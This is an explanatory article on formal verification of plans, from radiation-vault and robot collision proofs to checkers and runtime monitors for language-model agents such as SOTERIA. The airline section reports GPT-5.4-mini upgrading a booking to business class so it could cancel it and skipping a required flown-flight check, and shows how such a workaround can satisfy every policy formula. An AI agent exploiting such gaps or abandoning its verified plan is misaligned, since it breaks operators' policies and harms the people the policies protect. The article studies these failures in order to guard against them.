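Checking a loop for a limited number of rounds proves the claim for any number if those rounds cover every state the loop can reach. With k propositions, 2ᵏ − 1 rounds are enough, because a longer run must repeat a state. That is seven rounds for the vault, but with 30 propositions this argument requires 1,073,741,823. An invariant, if somebody can find one, proves the claim without any bound.

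### Run times with an uncertain platform

In *Platform-Aware Mission Planning* (2025), Panjkovic, Cimatti and colleagues measured how much computation such checks take when the machine carrying out a plan can behave in several ways. Their software must find a plan that reaches its goal, never gets stuck and never leads the machine into a forbidden state, however the machine behaves.

In one small example, a factory has to carry out two jobs of 20 time units each within a process that should last no more than 50. After the first job, a component must cool for ten time units, or for two with an explicit cooling action. The planner doesn't know about this:

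- If the second job starts one time unit after the first, it may be impossible, because the component is still hot.
- If it starts after 11 units, it can run, but the process exceeds its limit and the machine may enter the forbidden state.
- If the plan includes the cooling action, both jobs run and the process finishes in time.

The researchers compared two methods. One writes the whole problem as a single formula, "there is a plan such that every run of the machine is safe", and passes it to a solver. The other has an ordinary planner propose a plan, then checks it against the machine's possible runs. If the plan fails, the software finds the shortest beginning of the plan that cannot be made safe by changing the timing, and the planner must avoid that beginning in later proposals. In the tests, one to eight proposals were enough.

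Both methods are bounded. The bound is the number of steps the machine may take for each start or end of an action in the plan. The test problems came from variants of the factory and from a robot that has to send messages from several places without letting its transmitter go into standby and restart. Each run had a limit of four hours and 20 gigabytes of memory. These are the numbers of problems solved:

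| Machine steps per plan event | Single formula | Propose and check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 | 63 |
| 3 | 22 | 33 |
| 4 | 8 | 21 |
| 5 | 8 | 13 |
| total | 87 | 130 |

Separating the planner from the checker helped at every bound. But even with this method, raising the bound from two to five cut the number of solved problems by almost four fifths. At a bound of five, neither method solved any factory problem within four hours.

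These times include the search for a plan, so checking a finished plan should take less time. The benchmarks are also the researchers' own and are simpler than a working factory or spacecraft. Still, they show how quickly solving time can rise when the machine is allowed just a few more steps that the planner doesn't control. A low bound on these steps makes more problems solvable, but it is justified only if the machine can't exceed it. Panjkovic and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that such a limit exists, because most practical machines can change state only so often in the finite time a plan takes. They suggest that future work replace the bound with a method that proves there are no unsafe runs of any length.

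## Motion, radiation dose and the gap between model and facility

The proposition e is either true or false, so it treats a second beside the live beam the same as an hour. It also does not cover radiation that remains after the beam goes off. Suppose the equipment in the vault stays radioactive and gives anyone inside a dose of 2 millisieverts (mSv) an hour. The maintenance plan still satisfies ¬e at every step, but the technician's dose rises for as long as the work lasts. A 15-minute job gives a dose of 0.5 mSv, and a 30-minute job gives 1.0 mSv.

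### Adding up a dose

Let "dose" be the number of mSv the technician has received so far, with a limit of 3. Replacing a fuse takes 15 minutes and replacing a power supply takes 30. As assignments, the two jobs are:

- fuse: dose := dose + 0.5
- supply: dose := dose + 1.0

Regression works as it does for propositions, so [fuse](dose ≤ 3) becomes dose + 0.5 ≤ 3, which is dose ≤ 2.5. The axioms for plans then give three rules for the worst-case dose:

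- **Sequences add.** For "fuse; supply", regression through "supply" gives dose ≤ 2, and regression through "fuse" gives dose ≤ 1.5. Together the jobs cost 1.5 mSv.
- **Choices take the maximum.** For "fuse ∪ supply", both dose ≤ 2.5 and dose ≤ 2 have to hold, which is the same as dose ≤ 2. The choice costs 1.0 mSv.
- **Loops need a bound.** Three rounds of this choice cost up to 3.0 mSv, so the technician has to start from zero. For (fuse ∪ supply)\*, dose ≤ 3 − n would have to hold for every number of rounds n, and no starting dose satisfies that.

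Instead of fixing the number of rounds, a plan can check a dosimeter before each one. The plan (dose ≤ 2?; (fuse ∪ supply))\* has the invariant dose ≤ 3, because every round starts with at most 2 mSv and adds at most 1 mSv. A technician who only replaces fuses can then do five rounds.

Adding up the worst case of each round can overestimate the total dose. If there is only one spare power supply, the total dose over three rounds is at most 1.0 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.0 mSv. The proof can give this lower figure if a proposition records whether the spare is still there and "supply" requires the spare.

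Dose is easier to check than exposure in one respect, because it never falls. If it is within the limit at the end of a run, it was within the limit throughout. The formula [α](dose ≤ 3) therefore covers every moment of every run that finishes, but it doesn't cover a run that gets stuck, such as one where the door jams and the technician can't get out.

### Plans that contain differential equations

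The assignments treat each job as a sudden jump in dose. In a real vault the dose rises continuously, and the rate changes as the technician moves towards or away from the source. Differential dynamic logic, abbreviated dL, brings back the numbers that Fischer and Ladner had removed from Pratt's logic and also allows differential equations as steps of a plan. André Platzer, who developed it, gives an overview in *Hybrid dynamical systems logic and its refinements* (2025). In dL, staying in the vault for up to a quarter of an hour is:

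stay: {dose′ = 2, t′ = 1 & t ≤ 0.25}

The prime means "rate of change", here per hour, and t is a clock that starts at 0. The condition after & must stay true while the equation runs.

An equation may run for any length of time that this condition allows, including zero. So "stay" has a separate execution for every duration up to 15 minutes, and the box requires the limit to hold at the end of each one. Since every moment of the stay is the end of some execution, [stay](dose ≤ 3) means that the limit holds throughout the stay.

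For an equation with a known solution y(t), this is an axiom:

[x′ = f(x)]φ ↔ for all t ≥ 0, [x := y(t)]φ

If a condition follows &, a time counts only if the condition has held from the start up to that time. For "stay", dose + 2t ≤ 3 must hold for every t from 0 to 0.25, which again gives dose ≤ 2.5.

The axiom also works for movement. Suppose a vehicle at position x has speed v, brakes at a constant rate B and must not pass a wall at position w:

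1. [x′ = v, v′ = −B](x ≤ w) holds exactly when x + vt − Bt²/2 ≤ w for all t ≥ 0.
2. The left-hand side is largest at t = v/B, when the vehicle stops. There it equals x + v²/(2B).
3. The condition before braking is therefore v²/(2B) ≤ w − x, which means that the braking distance fits into the space that is left.

As Platzer notes, people usually write dL programs so that every intermediate state is also a possible final state, and the box then covers the whole motion. The temporal version of the logic handles other programs, such as "drive; park".

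Most differential equations have no formula for their solutions. A proof about such equations can use a *differential invariant*, a condition that stays true during the motion because of how its terms change. For example, a quantity that starts at zero and has a rate of change of zero stays at zero. For equations built from polynomials, the rules of dL can prove every true invariant of this kind and disprove every false one. A person may still have to find an invariant strong enough to imply safety.

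Platzer also describes a variant, differential game logic, for plans in which different parties make the choices. In his example, a car chooses one of two gears and then drives for an unknown length of time. If the controller chooses the gear, the game version requires only enough room for the braking gear.

### Robots that must not hit anything

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2017), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, used dL to prove that wheeled robots avoid collisions. They model the robot as a point that drives forward along circular arcs, and they enlarge the obstacles to account for its size. In each pass through the program's loop, the controller makes a decision and the robot then moves for at most a fixed time. The controller may always brake, and it may keep the robot still once it has stopped. It may speed up on a new arc only if the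 free distance satisfies a formula.

What counts as safe depends on who else is moving:

| Notion | What the proof guarantees | What it assumes about obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| static | the robot never touches an obstacle | they stand still |
| passive | the robot touches nothing while it is moving | they have a known top speed |
| passive friendly | the robot also leaves obstacles enough room to stop | their reaction time and braking power are known too |
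| passive orientation | the robot hits nothing in its field of view while moving, and can stop before it leaves that field | those outside the field of view keep clear of the robot |

Passive safety allows somebody to push a trolley into a robot that has stopped around a blind corner. The friendly version also requires the robot to leave the trolley enough room to stop, given its assumed braking ability. Part of the proof is a diamond formula, which means that the obstacle has at least one way to stop in time. The proof does not establish that the person pushing the trolley will actually brake.

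Because a robot could stay safe by never moving, Mitsch and colleagues also proved that theirs can reach a waypoint on a clear lane. They proved that it can cross an intersection too, provided that the crossing obstacle keeps moving at some minimum speed and doesn't block the way forever.

They used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for dL. For static safety, they wrote 12 lines of instructions, from which the prover produced a 30,355-step proof in 89 seconds. The proof of passive orientation safety took 173,989 steps and about 17 minutes. Most of that time went into arithmetic, which KeYmaera X passes to external solvers. The prover's trusted core has only a few thousand lines of code, but users also have to trust those solvers.

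### How much room the robot needs

On a straight line, the robot may accelerate only if the distance to the nearest obstacle is greater than

v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + vT)

Here v is the current speed, A the acceleration, B the braking rate and T the longest time between two decisions. For a robot that drives at 1 m/s, accelerates and brakes at 0.5 m/s², and decides at least every 0.2 seconds, the first term is 1.00 m and the second is 2 × 0.21 = 0.42 m, so more than 1.42 m must be free.

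Following the robot through the worst case gives the same number:

1. It accelerates for 0.2 seconds, covers 0.21 m and reaches 1.1 m/s.
2. It then brakes, which takes 1.1²/(2 × 0.5) = 1.21 m.
3. Together that is 1.42 m.

The loop invariant is that the free distance exceeds the braking distance at the current speed. If the robot had more than 1.42 m before it accelerated, it has more than 1.21 m afterwards, which is enough to brake from its new speed. If it has between 1.00 and 1.42 m, accelerating would break the invariant, and the simplest controller has to brake. A refined controller can also hold its speed if it has 1.20 m.

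The robot's controller is based on an older method, the dynamic window algorithm, which checks only whether the robot can brake in time from a given speed. At 1 m/s that check requires 1.00 m. It ignores the reaction time, which accounts for the other 0.42 m.

Each further uncertainty requires more room. These are the distances for the same robot:

| What the robot has to allow for | Free distance needed |
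|---|---|
| accurate readings, sound brakes, obstacles that stand still | 1.42 m |
| a position reading that is off by up to 0.1 m | 1.52 m |
| a speed reading that is off by up to 0.1 m/s | 1.67 m |
| brakes that may deliver only 80% of their normal force | 1.72 m |
| a person who may walk towards it at 1 m/s | 3.82 m |

The person adds 2.40 m because the robot may need 2.4 seconds to stop, and the person keeps walking during that time. The proofs use symbols where this table has numbers, so the same proof covers a faster robot or a worse sensor once someone inserts the right values.

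### When the facility departs from the model

These guarantees hold for the model. If the floor is wet and the brakes deliver less than the value entered in the model, the theorem is still true but no longer applies to the robot. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer describe how KeYmaera X can turn the model into a check that runs while the robot is driving. This method, ModelPlex, tests whether the change in readings from before to after a step is possible under the model.

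That test is a diamond formula, which is true if some execution of the model leads from the old readings to the new ones. Running the model during the drive would be too slow, so KeYmaera X derives a formula of plain arithmetic over the two sets of readings before the drive, with a proof that the formula is correct. The formula may be stricter than the model, in which case it causes false alarms.

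There are two kinds of monitor. A *controller monitor* checks each decision. For the robot at 1 m/s, it accepts "brake" at any time and "accelerate" only if the measured distance exceeds 1.42 m. The decision may come from any software, even if unverified, and the same kind of check can be applied to a language model's tool calls. A *model monitor* also checks the physics. After braking from 1 m/s for 0.2 seconds, the robot should be moving at 0.90 m/s and have covered 0.19 m. If it is still moving at 0.98 m/s, the brakes are delivering only a fifth of the deceleration the model assumes, and the monitor triggers a fail-safe action such as an emergency stop.

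But the emergency stop uses the same brakes on the same wet floor. From 0.98 m/s the robot needs another 4.8 m to stop, and it may have only slightly more than 0.8 m. The monitor detects the problem after a fifth of a second, which is already too late. Fulton and Platzer therefore limit the guarantee to deviations with a known bound. Allowing for this floor from the start would mean keeping 6.26 m free, so the facility has to choose between keeping that distance and accepting a proof that doesn't cover wet floors.

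They also describe Justified Speculative Control, a method for robots that learn by trial and error. While the model monitor confirms the model, the robot may try only actions that the controller monitor accepts. Once the model fails, the proof no longer supports the list of accepted actions, and the robot may try anything. A refined version rewards the robot for reducing the difference between the model's predictions and the sensor measurements. In experiments, this quickly brought the robot back to situations that the model covers, but there is no proof that it always will.

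A monitor checks only the sensor readings, so it can miss a constant error in them. Suppose the distance sensor always reads 0.8 m too much, so that it shows 2.0 m when the obstacle is 1.2 m away. While the robot approaches, the reading shrinks exactly as the model predicts, so both monitors accept everything and the robot accelerates. Even if it brakes at the next decision, it hits the obstacle at 0.47 m/s.

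A frozen sensor is easier to detect, at least when obstacles stand still. If the reading stays at 2.0 m while the robot moves forward, that would mean the obstacle had moved, which the model excludes. If obstacles may move, the monitor accepts the frozen reading, because it could come from a person walking away at the robot's speed. Catching these errors requires a second sensor that is unlikely to fail in the same way, such as a bumper switch.

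### A nuclear inspection robot and the use of probabilities

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) combines two model checkers for a robot that inspects a nuclear store. The robot is an illustrative example that no facility has deployed. It visits four points in a fixed order, measures the radiation at each and has to stay out of forbidden zones. Its safety controller has three modes. The robot patrols at full speed when readings are normal, slows down when they are raised, and stops and waits for somebody to recover it when they are critical. In the last two modes, the controller ignores the operator's commands.

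The researchers drew the controller as a state machine in RoboChart, a modelling language for robots, and checked it with FDR4, which explores every possible sequence of events. One requirement is that the right command (full speed, slow or stop) follows each reading. FDR4 tests this by searching for a sequence with a wrong command. A controller that froze after a critical reading would pass this test, much as an impossible action makes every box formula true. A separate check that the controller never gets stuck rules this out, because the only event the requirement allows after a reading is the right command. FDR4 confirmed that the controller, which has 209 states, never gets stuck.

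Stopping is the natural fail-safe action for a robot that might hit something. It is less clearly right near a source of radiation, because the robot keeps accumulating dose while it waits, and anyone who comes to fetch it is exposed too. None of the listed requirements concerns the people who recover the robot.

"The robot never enters a forbidden zone" can't be proved in this example because the researchers assume that every move has a 1% chance of ending in one, whatever the cause. The box formula is therefore false however good the controller is. So they built a second model for PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, which can compute how likely the robot is to finish its route, enter a forbidden zone or run low on battery.

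With a 1% risk per move, a mission with all four moves has a 1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9% chance of entering a forbidden zone. If the robot ran this mission every week for a year, the chance of at least one such entry would be about 88%. The 1% is an assumption made for the example, and the results are only as accurate as that number.

PRISM can also compute averages, such as the expected "dose" per mission. In this model, "dose" means the number of time steps with a raised or critical reading. A step just above the warning level counts as much as one far above the critical level, so the result can't be compared with a limit in mSv.

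Two of the formulas also differ from their descriptions. One should guarantee that a critical reading always makes the robot stop. As printed, it is

P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 2 & sw = 2)]

which means that every mission is certain to reach a moment with a critical reading and the robot in its stop mode. Critical readings have a probability of only 2% per move, so most missions never have one, and the formula is false even for a perfect controller. The description calls for something like P ≥ 1 [G (rad = 2 → F sw = 2)], "whenever a reading is critical, the robot later enters its stop mode". The formula for raised readings has the same problem.

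Fulton and Platzer argue that a proof must cover even a disturbance with a 5% probability, because it can still happen at some point on a long drive. If such a disturbance had an independent 5% chance at each decision, a robot that decides five times a second would have a 99.4% chance of encountering it at least once within 20 seconds. So "never" is the right claim wherever the controller can guarantee it, as with the speed command after a reading. Events the controller can't prevent can only be given a probability.

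The two can also be combined. Mitsch and colleagues suggest taking the bounds in their formulas from measurements, for example a top speed that nearly all obstacles stay below. The proof then covers every case within the bound, and the remaining risk is the probability of a faster obstacle.

Abeywickrama and colleagues also wrote software that reruns PRISM whenever someone saves changes to the list of properties, then updates the written safety argument, though results from FDR4 still have to be linked to it by hand. The team plans to build run-time monitors that reopen parts of the argument when the robot's surroundings violate an assumption. Until those exist, if the robot strayed into forbidden zones on 3% of its moves, the safety argument would still be based on a rate of 1%.

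## Checking plans written by language models

A language model can write a plan for the vault in seconds, but nothing in how it works guarantees that the steps are possible or safe. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) gave four models 50 planning tasks in ordinary English and checked each action against a hidden PDDL model. When the models wrote out a complete plan, the best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks. Ten of the tasks had no solution, and the models recognised this in fewer than 10% of runs.

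Developers therefore put a checker between the model and the world. The usual arrangement has four steps:

1. The language model proposes a plan.
2. A translator turns the plan, and often the safety rules too, into a formal language.
3. A checker accepts the plan or returns a fault.
4. The model uses the fault to repair the plan, up to a fixed number of attempts.

If the model proposes "open; off; enter" for the vault in state 100, the checker returns "exposure after step 1", and the model may swap the first two steps. The checker then examines the new plan from the beginning, so nobody has to trust the repair.

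*Guardian Angels in the Wild* uses this loop for devices such as automated insulin pumps. The model writes the whole plan as structured data, and a simulator checks it before any of it is carried out. An unsafe plan triggers a limited number of repairs or a fail-safe response. In *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, the checker also reports why a plan is unsafe.

Each failed attempt takes time and computation. *SLoSa* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore also uses the checker during training, to set a small model's reward according to the first check its plan fails. The trained models solved 70.5% to 76.0% of the PDDL tasks. Since about a quarter of the plans still fail, the system keeps using the checker while the robot is working.

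Few of these systems use PDL. According to Dantas and colleagues, temporal logic is the main language for specifying such plans, and model checking is the most common way to check them. Other systems generate verification conditions. The ideas behind tests, memory propositions and executability also apply to both methods.

### An airline plan that skips a check

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for *agents*, which are language models that act by calling software tools. In its main example, a passenger asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation. Under two of the airline's rules, the agent must first confirm that the passenger hasn't flown any part of the trip, and the booking must be at most 24 hours old.

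The model has to write its plan as a *guarded transition system*, a graph of stages connected by transitions. Each transition makes at most one tool call, and a *guard*, a condition on the data collected so far, determines which transition the plan takes. The model's first plan looks up the reservation, computes the hours since booking, and then cancels or refuses. In PDL, with h for the number of hours, it would be:

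lookup; hours; ((h ≤ 24?; cancel) ∪ (h > 24?; refuse))

This plan never checks whether the passenger has flown. The booking software would carry out the cancellation anyway, because it doesn't enforce the airline's policy.

Regression shows that the plan is not guaranteed to obey the rule. Let f be a memory proposition that means "a check has confirmed that no flight on this reservation has been flown". The rule requires f to be true just before "cancel", and the test axiom turns this requirement into h ≤ 24 → f. Since the booking may be recent, and neither "lookup" nor "hours" changes f, the plan is sure to obey the rule only if f is true at the start, but f is false then.

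SOTERIA works forwards instead. For each stage it computes a *symbolic state*, a formula that describes everything the plan may know on arrival. To get from one stage to the next, it adds the guard and whatever the tool's contract guarantees about the result. Where branches meet, it joins their formulas with "or". It then passes three kinds of condition to Dafny, an automated program verifier:

- **Contracts.** The symbolic state and the guard must imply the precondition of the next tool call.
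- **Progress.** The plan must be able to reach every stage, and at least one guard must be true at each stage that has guards.
- **Policy.** Every run that reaches an end stage must satisfy all the airline's rules.

For the policy check, SOTERIA adds a log that exists only in the proof and records the order, inputs and result of each relevant call. The rule about flown flights becomes a formula requiring that, for every cancellation in the log, an earlier flown-flight check of the same reservation returned "true". In the model's plan, the log contains a cancellation but no such check, so Dafny can't prove the formula. SOTERIA then returns the name of the broken rule to the model, which has eight retries to repair the plan.

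| Dynamic logic | Counterpart in SOTERIA |
|---|---|
| test φ? | guard on a transition |
| [α]φ | condition at every end stage |
| each step is possible after every execution of the earlier steps | contract and progress checks |
| memory proposition | log of earlier calls |

In the vault example, checking only the end of the plan missed an exposure halfway through. Here, checking the end is enough because the log never loses an entry. If the plan cancels a reservation without an earlier check, that cancellation is still in the log at the end.

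The progress check also protects against contradictory contracts. Dafny could prove any condition about later stages from a contradiction. But a contradictory symbolic state also means the plan can never reach those stages, so SOTERIA rejects the plan.

In SOTERIA, standard procedures, such as cancelling or refunding, become sub-plans that larger plans use only through their contracts. With a library of these sub-plans, 65 of 68 plans by GPT-5.4-mini for the airline tasks passed within the allowed retries, compared with 38 of 60 without it. SOTERIA rejects plans that contain cycles, so it never needs a loop invariant, but it can't accept a plan such as "keep trying until the payment goes through".

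### How much the proof contributes

An agent can depart from a plan that has been proved safe, so SOTERIA adds a monitor that checks each tool call just before it runs and blocks any call that would break a rule.

He and colleagues tested the whole system on 207 tasks, with 50 from an airline benchmark, 114 from a retail benchmark and 43 from Toolathlon, which involves work with files, documents and command lines. They compared it with an agent that had no guardrail, one with a language model as judge, and two with monitors based on rules. A run counts as a success only if the agent completes the task without breaking a rule. Each cell gives the success rate of the best alternative, followed by SOTERIA's, in per cent:

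| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 → 60.0 | 20.2 → 35.1 | 2.3 → 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 → 62.0 | 38.6 → 45.6 | 2.3 → 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 → 70.0 | 31.6 → 56.1 | 4.7 → 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 → 88.0 | 46.5 → 90.4 | 11.6 → 18.6 |

The gains range from 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points. SOTERIA's agents broke no rules in any task, a conformance of 100%, while the alternatives reached at most 93%.

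To find out which part of the system was responsible, He and colleagues added the parts one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: success | conformance | Gemini 3 Flash: success | conformance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plan without proof | 44% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
| + proof | 46% | 80% | 32% | 56% |
| + sub-plans | 50% | 80% | 38% | 58% |
| + monitor | 60% | 100% | 62% | 100% |

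The proof raised GPT-5.4-mini's success rate by two points, which is one task out of 50, but not Gemini's. The monitor added 10 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 24 for Gemini, and removed all the remaining violations. Nearly all of GPT-5.4-mini's plans passed the check when it had sub-plans, so most of its violations that remained after the proof probably came from the agent not following its plan.

However, the table has no row for a monitor combined with an unproved plan. That combination might do just as well, or the proved plan might be what helps an agent recover after the monitor blocks a call. AgentSpec, one of the rule-based monitors, has no plan. In a separate comparison of five runs with GPT-5.4-mini, it succeeded on 48.0% of the airline tasks and SOTERIA on 50.8%, with overlapping confidence intervals. SOTERIA had only three retries in these runs. Its lead was much larger with Opus,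 88% to 56%, but those figures come from a single run.

The 100% conformance figure mainly confirms that the monitor works, because the monitor blocks violations of the same formulas that the experiment counts. It doesn't measure how well the formulas express the airline's policy.

SOTERIA also did not always help agents finish their work. Opus without a guardrail completed 30.2% of the Toolathlon tasks, but only 11.6% without a violation. With SOTERIA it completed 18.6%, all without violations. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a violation does. SOTERIA raised Opus's cost per airline task from $0.32 to $0.80, because the model writes a new plan at each turn of the conversation. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, it cut the cost from $0.97 to $0.43.

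### When the model also writes the translation

SOTERIA's planner writes directly in a formal language. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) instead had language models translate plans from ordinary English, using PlanBench, a benchmark with known answers. The models wrote each plan as a transition model for the model checker NuSMV, with a variable that counts the steps, and the goal as an LTL formula. For comparison, the researchers also asked the same models to judge the plans directly.

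| Model | Method | No verdict | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | through NuSMV | 34.61% | 52.06% | 59.19% | 45.54% |
| GPT-5 | through NuSMV | 6.87% | 95.89% | 99.44% | 93.34% |
| GPT-4o | direct judgement | 0% | 80.37% | 97.00% | 67.99% |
| GPT-5 | direct judgement | 0% | 99.59% | 99.65% | 99.65% |

Precision is the share of accepted plans that are valid, and recall is the share of valid plans that the method accepts. These scores leave out cases with no verdict, usually because NuSMV couldn't read the file the language model wrote. If those cases count as errors, GPT-5's accuracy through NuSMV drops to about 89%.

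Using NuSMV therefore made GPT-5 less accurate and took about three times as long, but it gives people a file they can inspect and, for a rejected plan, a counterexample. NuSMV correctly checks the file it receives, so the mistakes almost certainly come from the translation. Ramani and colleagues found cases in which GPT-5's file passed the check but didn't fully reflect the plan.

The property checked in this study was F(goal), "the plan eventually reaches its goal", which is not a safety rule. Checking it can also miss an impossible step. In the translation, an action's effects occur only if its preconditions hold. If the step counter advances regardless, a failed action does nothing and the plan continues. The vault plan "enter; off; open; enter" would then pass from 100 with the goal of having a technician inside, even though nobody can carry out its first step.

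GPT-5's success as a direct judge may not extend to rules about quantities and time. Nguyen reports in *VerAct* that having language models verify their own actions reduced performance by 41%, mainly because they confused the order of events or made arithmetic errors. The constraints included limits on medication and spending. In VerAct, the language model proposes actions and symbolic software checks their safety. Over 28,080 episodes with four models, it succeeded in 80.1% and broke no constraints, while guardrails that rely on generated code had a success rate of 15.4%. As with SOTERIA, zero violations is expected if the checker enforces the same constraints that the experiment uses to count violations.

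### Joining plans that are each safe

Checking short plans and then joining them would save work, as long as the joined plan is also safe. Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024) offer a theorem for showing this in *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*.

Researchers had GPT-4o-mini write short programs for robots, converted each program into a transition model and checked it with NuSMV. The transition model lets observations change in any way between steps. In one test, a robot must never drive immediately after seeing a pedestrian. GPT-4o-mini's first plan for a right turn stopped for a pedestrian and then drove on without looking again. NuSMV returned a counterexample in which a second pedestrian arrives after the robot has stopped.

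The theorem concerns a safety rule and two plans that run one after the other. A *bad prefix* is the beginning of a run that has already broken the rule. The joined plan is supposed to be safe under two conditions:

1. Each plan satisfies the rule by itself.
2. If a run has no bad prefix so far, adding the last state of the first plan and the first state of the second doesn't create one.

These conditions are sufficient for rules about one state or two neighbouring states, like the rule about pedestrians, but not for every safety rule, although the theorem is stated that generally. For example, a rule might say that once the door has opened, the beam must not come on until somebody has searched the vault. The plan "open; close" obeys this rule because the beam never comes on, and "on" obeys it because the door never opens. In Yang and colleagues' models, each plan begins in a state where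 no action has happened yet, so the join itself breaks no rule. But the joined plan "open; close; on" breaks this one, because the beam comes on after the door has opened and nobody has searched the vault.

The error in the proof is inferring that the second part of the run is harmless because the second plan is safe by itself. The check of that plan assumed no history, but in this run the door has already been open. Adding the memory proposition s to the contracts fixes the error, so that "on" requires s and "open; close" ends with s false.

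SOTERIA has a similar problem. The proof of a larger plan leaves out the calls inside its sub-plans, so a rule that links calls in two sub-plans has to appear in their contracts. SOTERIA's monitor can still catch a violation, because it has access to the calls the agent actually makes.

### A correct proof of the wrong rule

Suppose a language model receives the rule "search the vault before switching on the beam" and translates it as "for every *on*, there is an earlier *search*". This follows the English closely, and it has the same form as the airline's rule about flown flights. Now take this plan from state 100:

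search; off; open; enter; close; on

A checker can prove that the plan obeys the rule, because a search comes before "on". Yet the plan ends in 101, with a person shut in beside the live beam. The proof is correct, but to express the rule the experts meant, the formula should also have required that nobody opens the door between the search and "on".

Dantas and colleagues call translation the bottleneck of the whole field and cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL had the right meaning. Those figures appear to come from Planetarium, a 2024 benchmark, so they are a poor measure of current models.

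Newer results vary with the subject. *BODHI* (2026) tested nine models on 245 tasks of writing specifications for an operating system's kernel. Claude Opus 4.6 made errors in the logic of the translation on only 0.4% of the tasks, or about one task. Nearly all its other errors of meaning involved patterns specific to the field. Qwen3, a weaker model, had its errors of meaning split almost evenly between the two kinds. The error in the vault rule is of the second kind, because a model can translate "before" correctly and still leave out the fact that opening the door makes the search worthless.

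In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), seven systems translated mathematical statements into Lean. A check of the translations' meaning rejected 145 of them, and a two-stage review confirmed that 132 of those were wrong. Many were vacuous, either because the statement was always true or because its assumptions could never hold. The review covered only rejected translations, so it doesn't give an overall error rate. A vacuous translation of a safety rule would be especially dangerous, since every plan would pass.

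None of these studies measures how often language models mistranslate safety rules for plans, but they do show which errors are easy to find. Syntax errors are usually easy to spot because the checker can't read the file. For example, some of the faulty specifications in *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) contained stray Markdown formatting. Errors of meaning are harder to find because the checker can still read the file.

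Sometimes the English requirement is itself unclear. One requirement in the tests of *LTLGuard* (2026) reads "a must always hold, but if is exceeds, it allow two timestamps to recover". The researchers couldn't work out what it meant, even with the reference formula. No translator can fix this, so somebody has to ask whoever wrote the requirement.

A translation can also lose meaning between the formula and the proof. Another of SOTERIA's airline rules requires a refund amount to come from a lookup of the same reservation. But the Dafny proof labels data only with the tool that produced it, not with the particular call. Suppose a plan looks up two reservations and refunds the first using the price of the second. The amount has the label "reservation lookup", and the log contains a lookup of the first reservation, so the plan would pass.

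### What a reviewer can catch

In SOTERIA, a language model drafts the formulas and people check them. He et al. went through each policy clause by clause to make sure that every rule about changing data had at least one formula, provided that a violation could be detected from a record of tool calls. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced 24 formulas for the airline benchmark, 33 for retail and 41 for Toolathlon. While auditing the test results, they found more formulas to correct and some that were missing.

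Comparing each formula with its clause can reveal a reversed order, a wrong number or a missing rule. Trying the formula on a few plans can catch more errors. Xu and colleagues keep a constraint in their training data only if it rejects a previously valid plan and still allows another. This removes constraints that rule out no valid plans or all of them.

The faulty search rule would pass that filter. It rejects the original maintenance plan, which has no search, and accepts the version with "search" just before "on". To expose the mistake, a reviewer has to think of a third plan, in which somebody searches the vault and then opens the door. Xu and colleagues caution that their filter doesn't show that the constraints capture every real hazard. Sulc and Hellert's accelerator axioms also looked reasonable one at a time but excluded the wrong things.

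Clause-by-clause review is weakest at catching violations that combine permitted steps. In one test without a guardrail, a passenger asked GPT-5.4-mini to cancel two reservations. The airline allows business-class bookings to be cancelled, so the agent upgraded one reservation to business class and then cancelled it. The benchmark gave the agent full credit, but He et al. call the upgrade an unintended workaround that the policy doesn't permit. They also note that the agent didn't check whether any of the flights had already been flown.

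Their formulas would detect the skipped check but not necessarily the workaround. As printed, the eligibility formula requires only an earlier lookup that shows, for example, a business-class cabin. An agent could upgrade the reservation, look it up again, confirm that nobody has flown and then cancel. This plan satisfies both cancellation formulas, and the five about booking changes allow the upgrade as long as the agent pays with a card from the passenger's profile. Each formula matches its clause, so a reviewer who compares them one by one would find no mismatch.

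Searching for unwanted plans is more likely to find such a gap. The reviewer can have a planner search for a way to cancel an ineligible reservation while obeying every formula. If the planner finds one, the reviewer can decide whether the airline would accept it. But the reviewer has to think of the unwanted result first. Rules about what the agent tells a passenger can't be checked at all if the record contains only tool calls.

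### When the agent leaves its plan

A proof of [α]φ covers only the executions of α. Suppose a checker has proved the plan "off; open; enter; leave; close; on" safe at every step, but the agent skips "leave". After "close", the vault is in state 001, with a person inside and the beam off. If the agent continues with "on", that person is exposed to the beam, even though the proof is correct.

A monitor that checks the next state would block "on". The agent then needs another way to proceed, which the proved plan may not contain. The agent skipped "leave" and can't do it now because the door is shut. It has to open the door first, but the plan doesn't include that step at this point.

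SOTERIA offers two ways to handle such departures. In *guided* mode, the agent sees the remaining steps of its plan but may call any tool, and the monitor blocks only calls that break a rule. If the plan offers no alternative after a blocked call, the agent must find one itself. In *strict* mode, the agent may make only the calls that the plan allows at that stage. For example, if a passenger also asks to see reservation RES456 just before the agent cancels RES123, guided mode permits this harmless lookup but strict mode blocks it.

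The monitor can prevent a forbidden call, but it can't force the agent to make a required one. For example, one Toolathlon rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. The plan's proof covers this rule because every path to a successful end includes the reading step. If the agent departs from the plan and stops after writing, the monitor can only report the omission.

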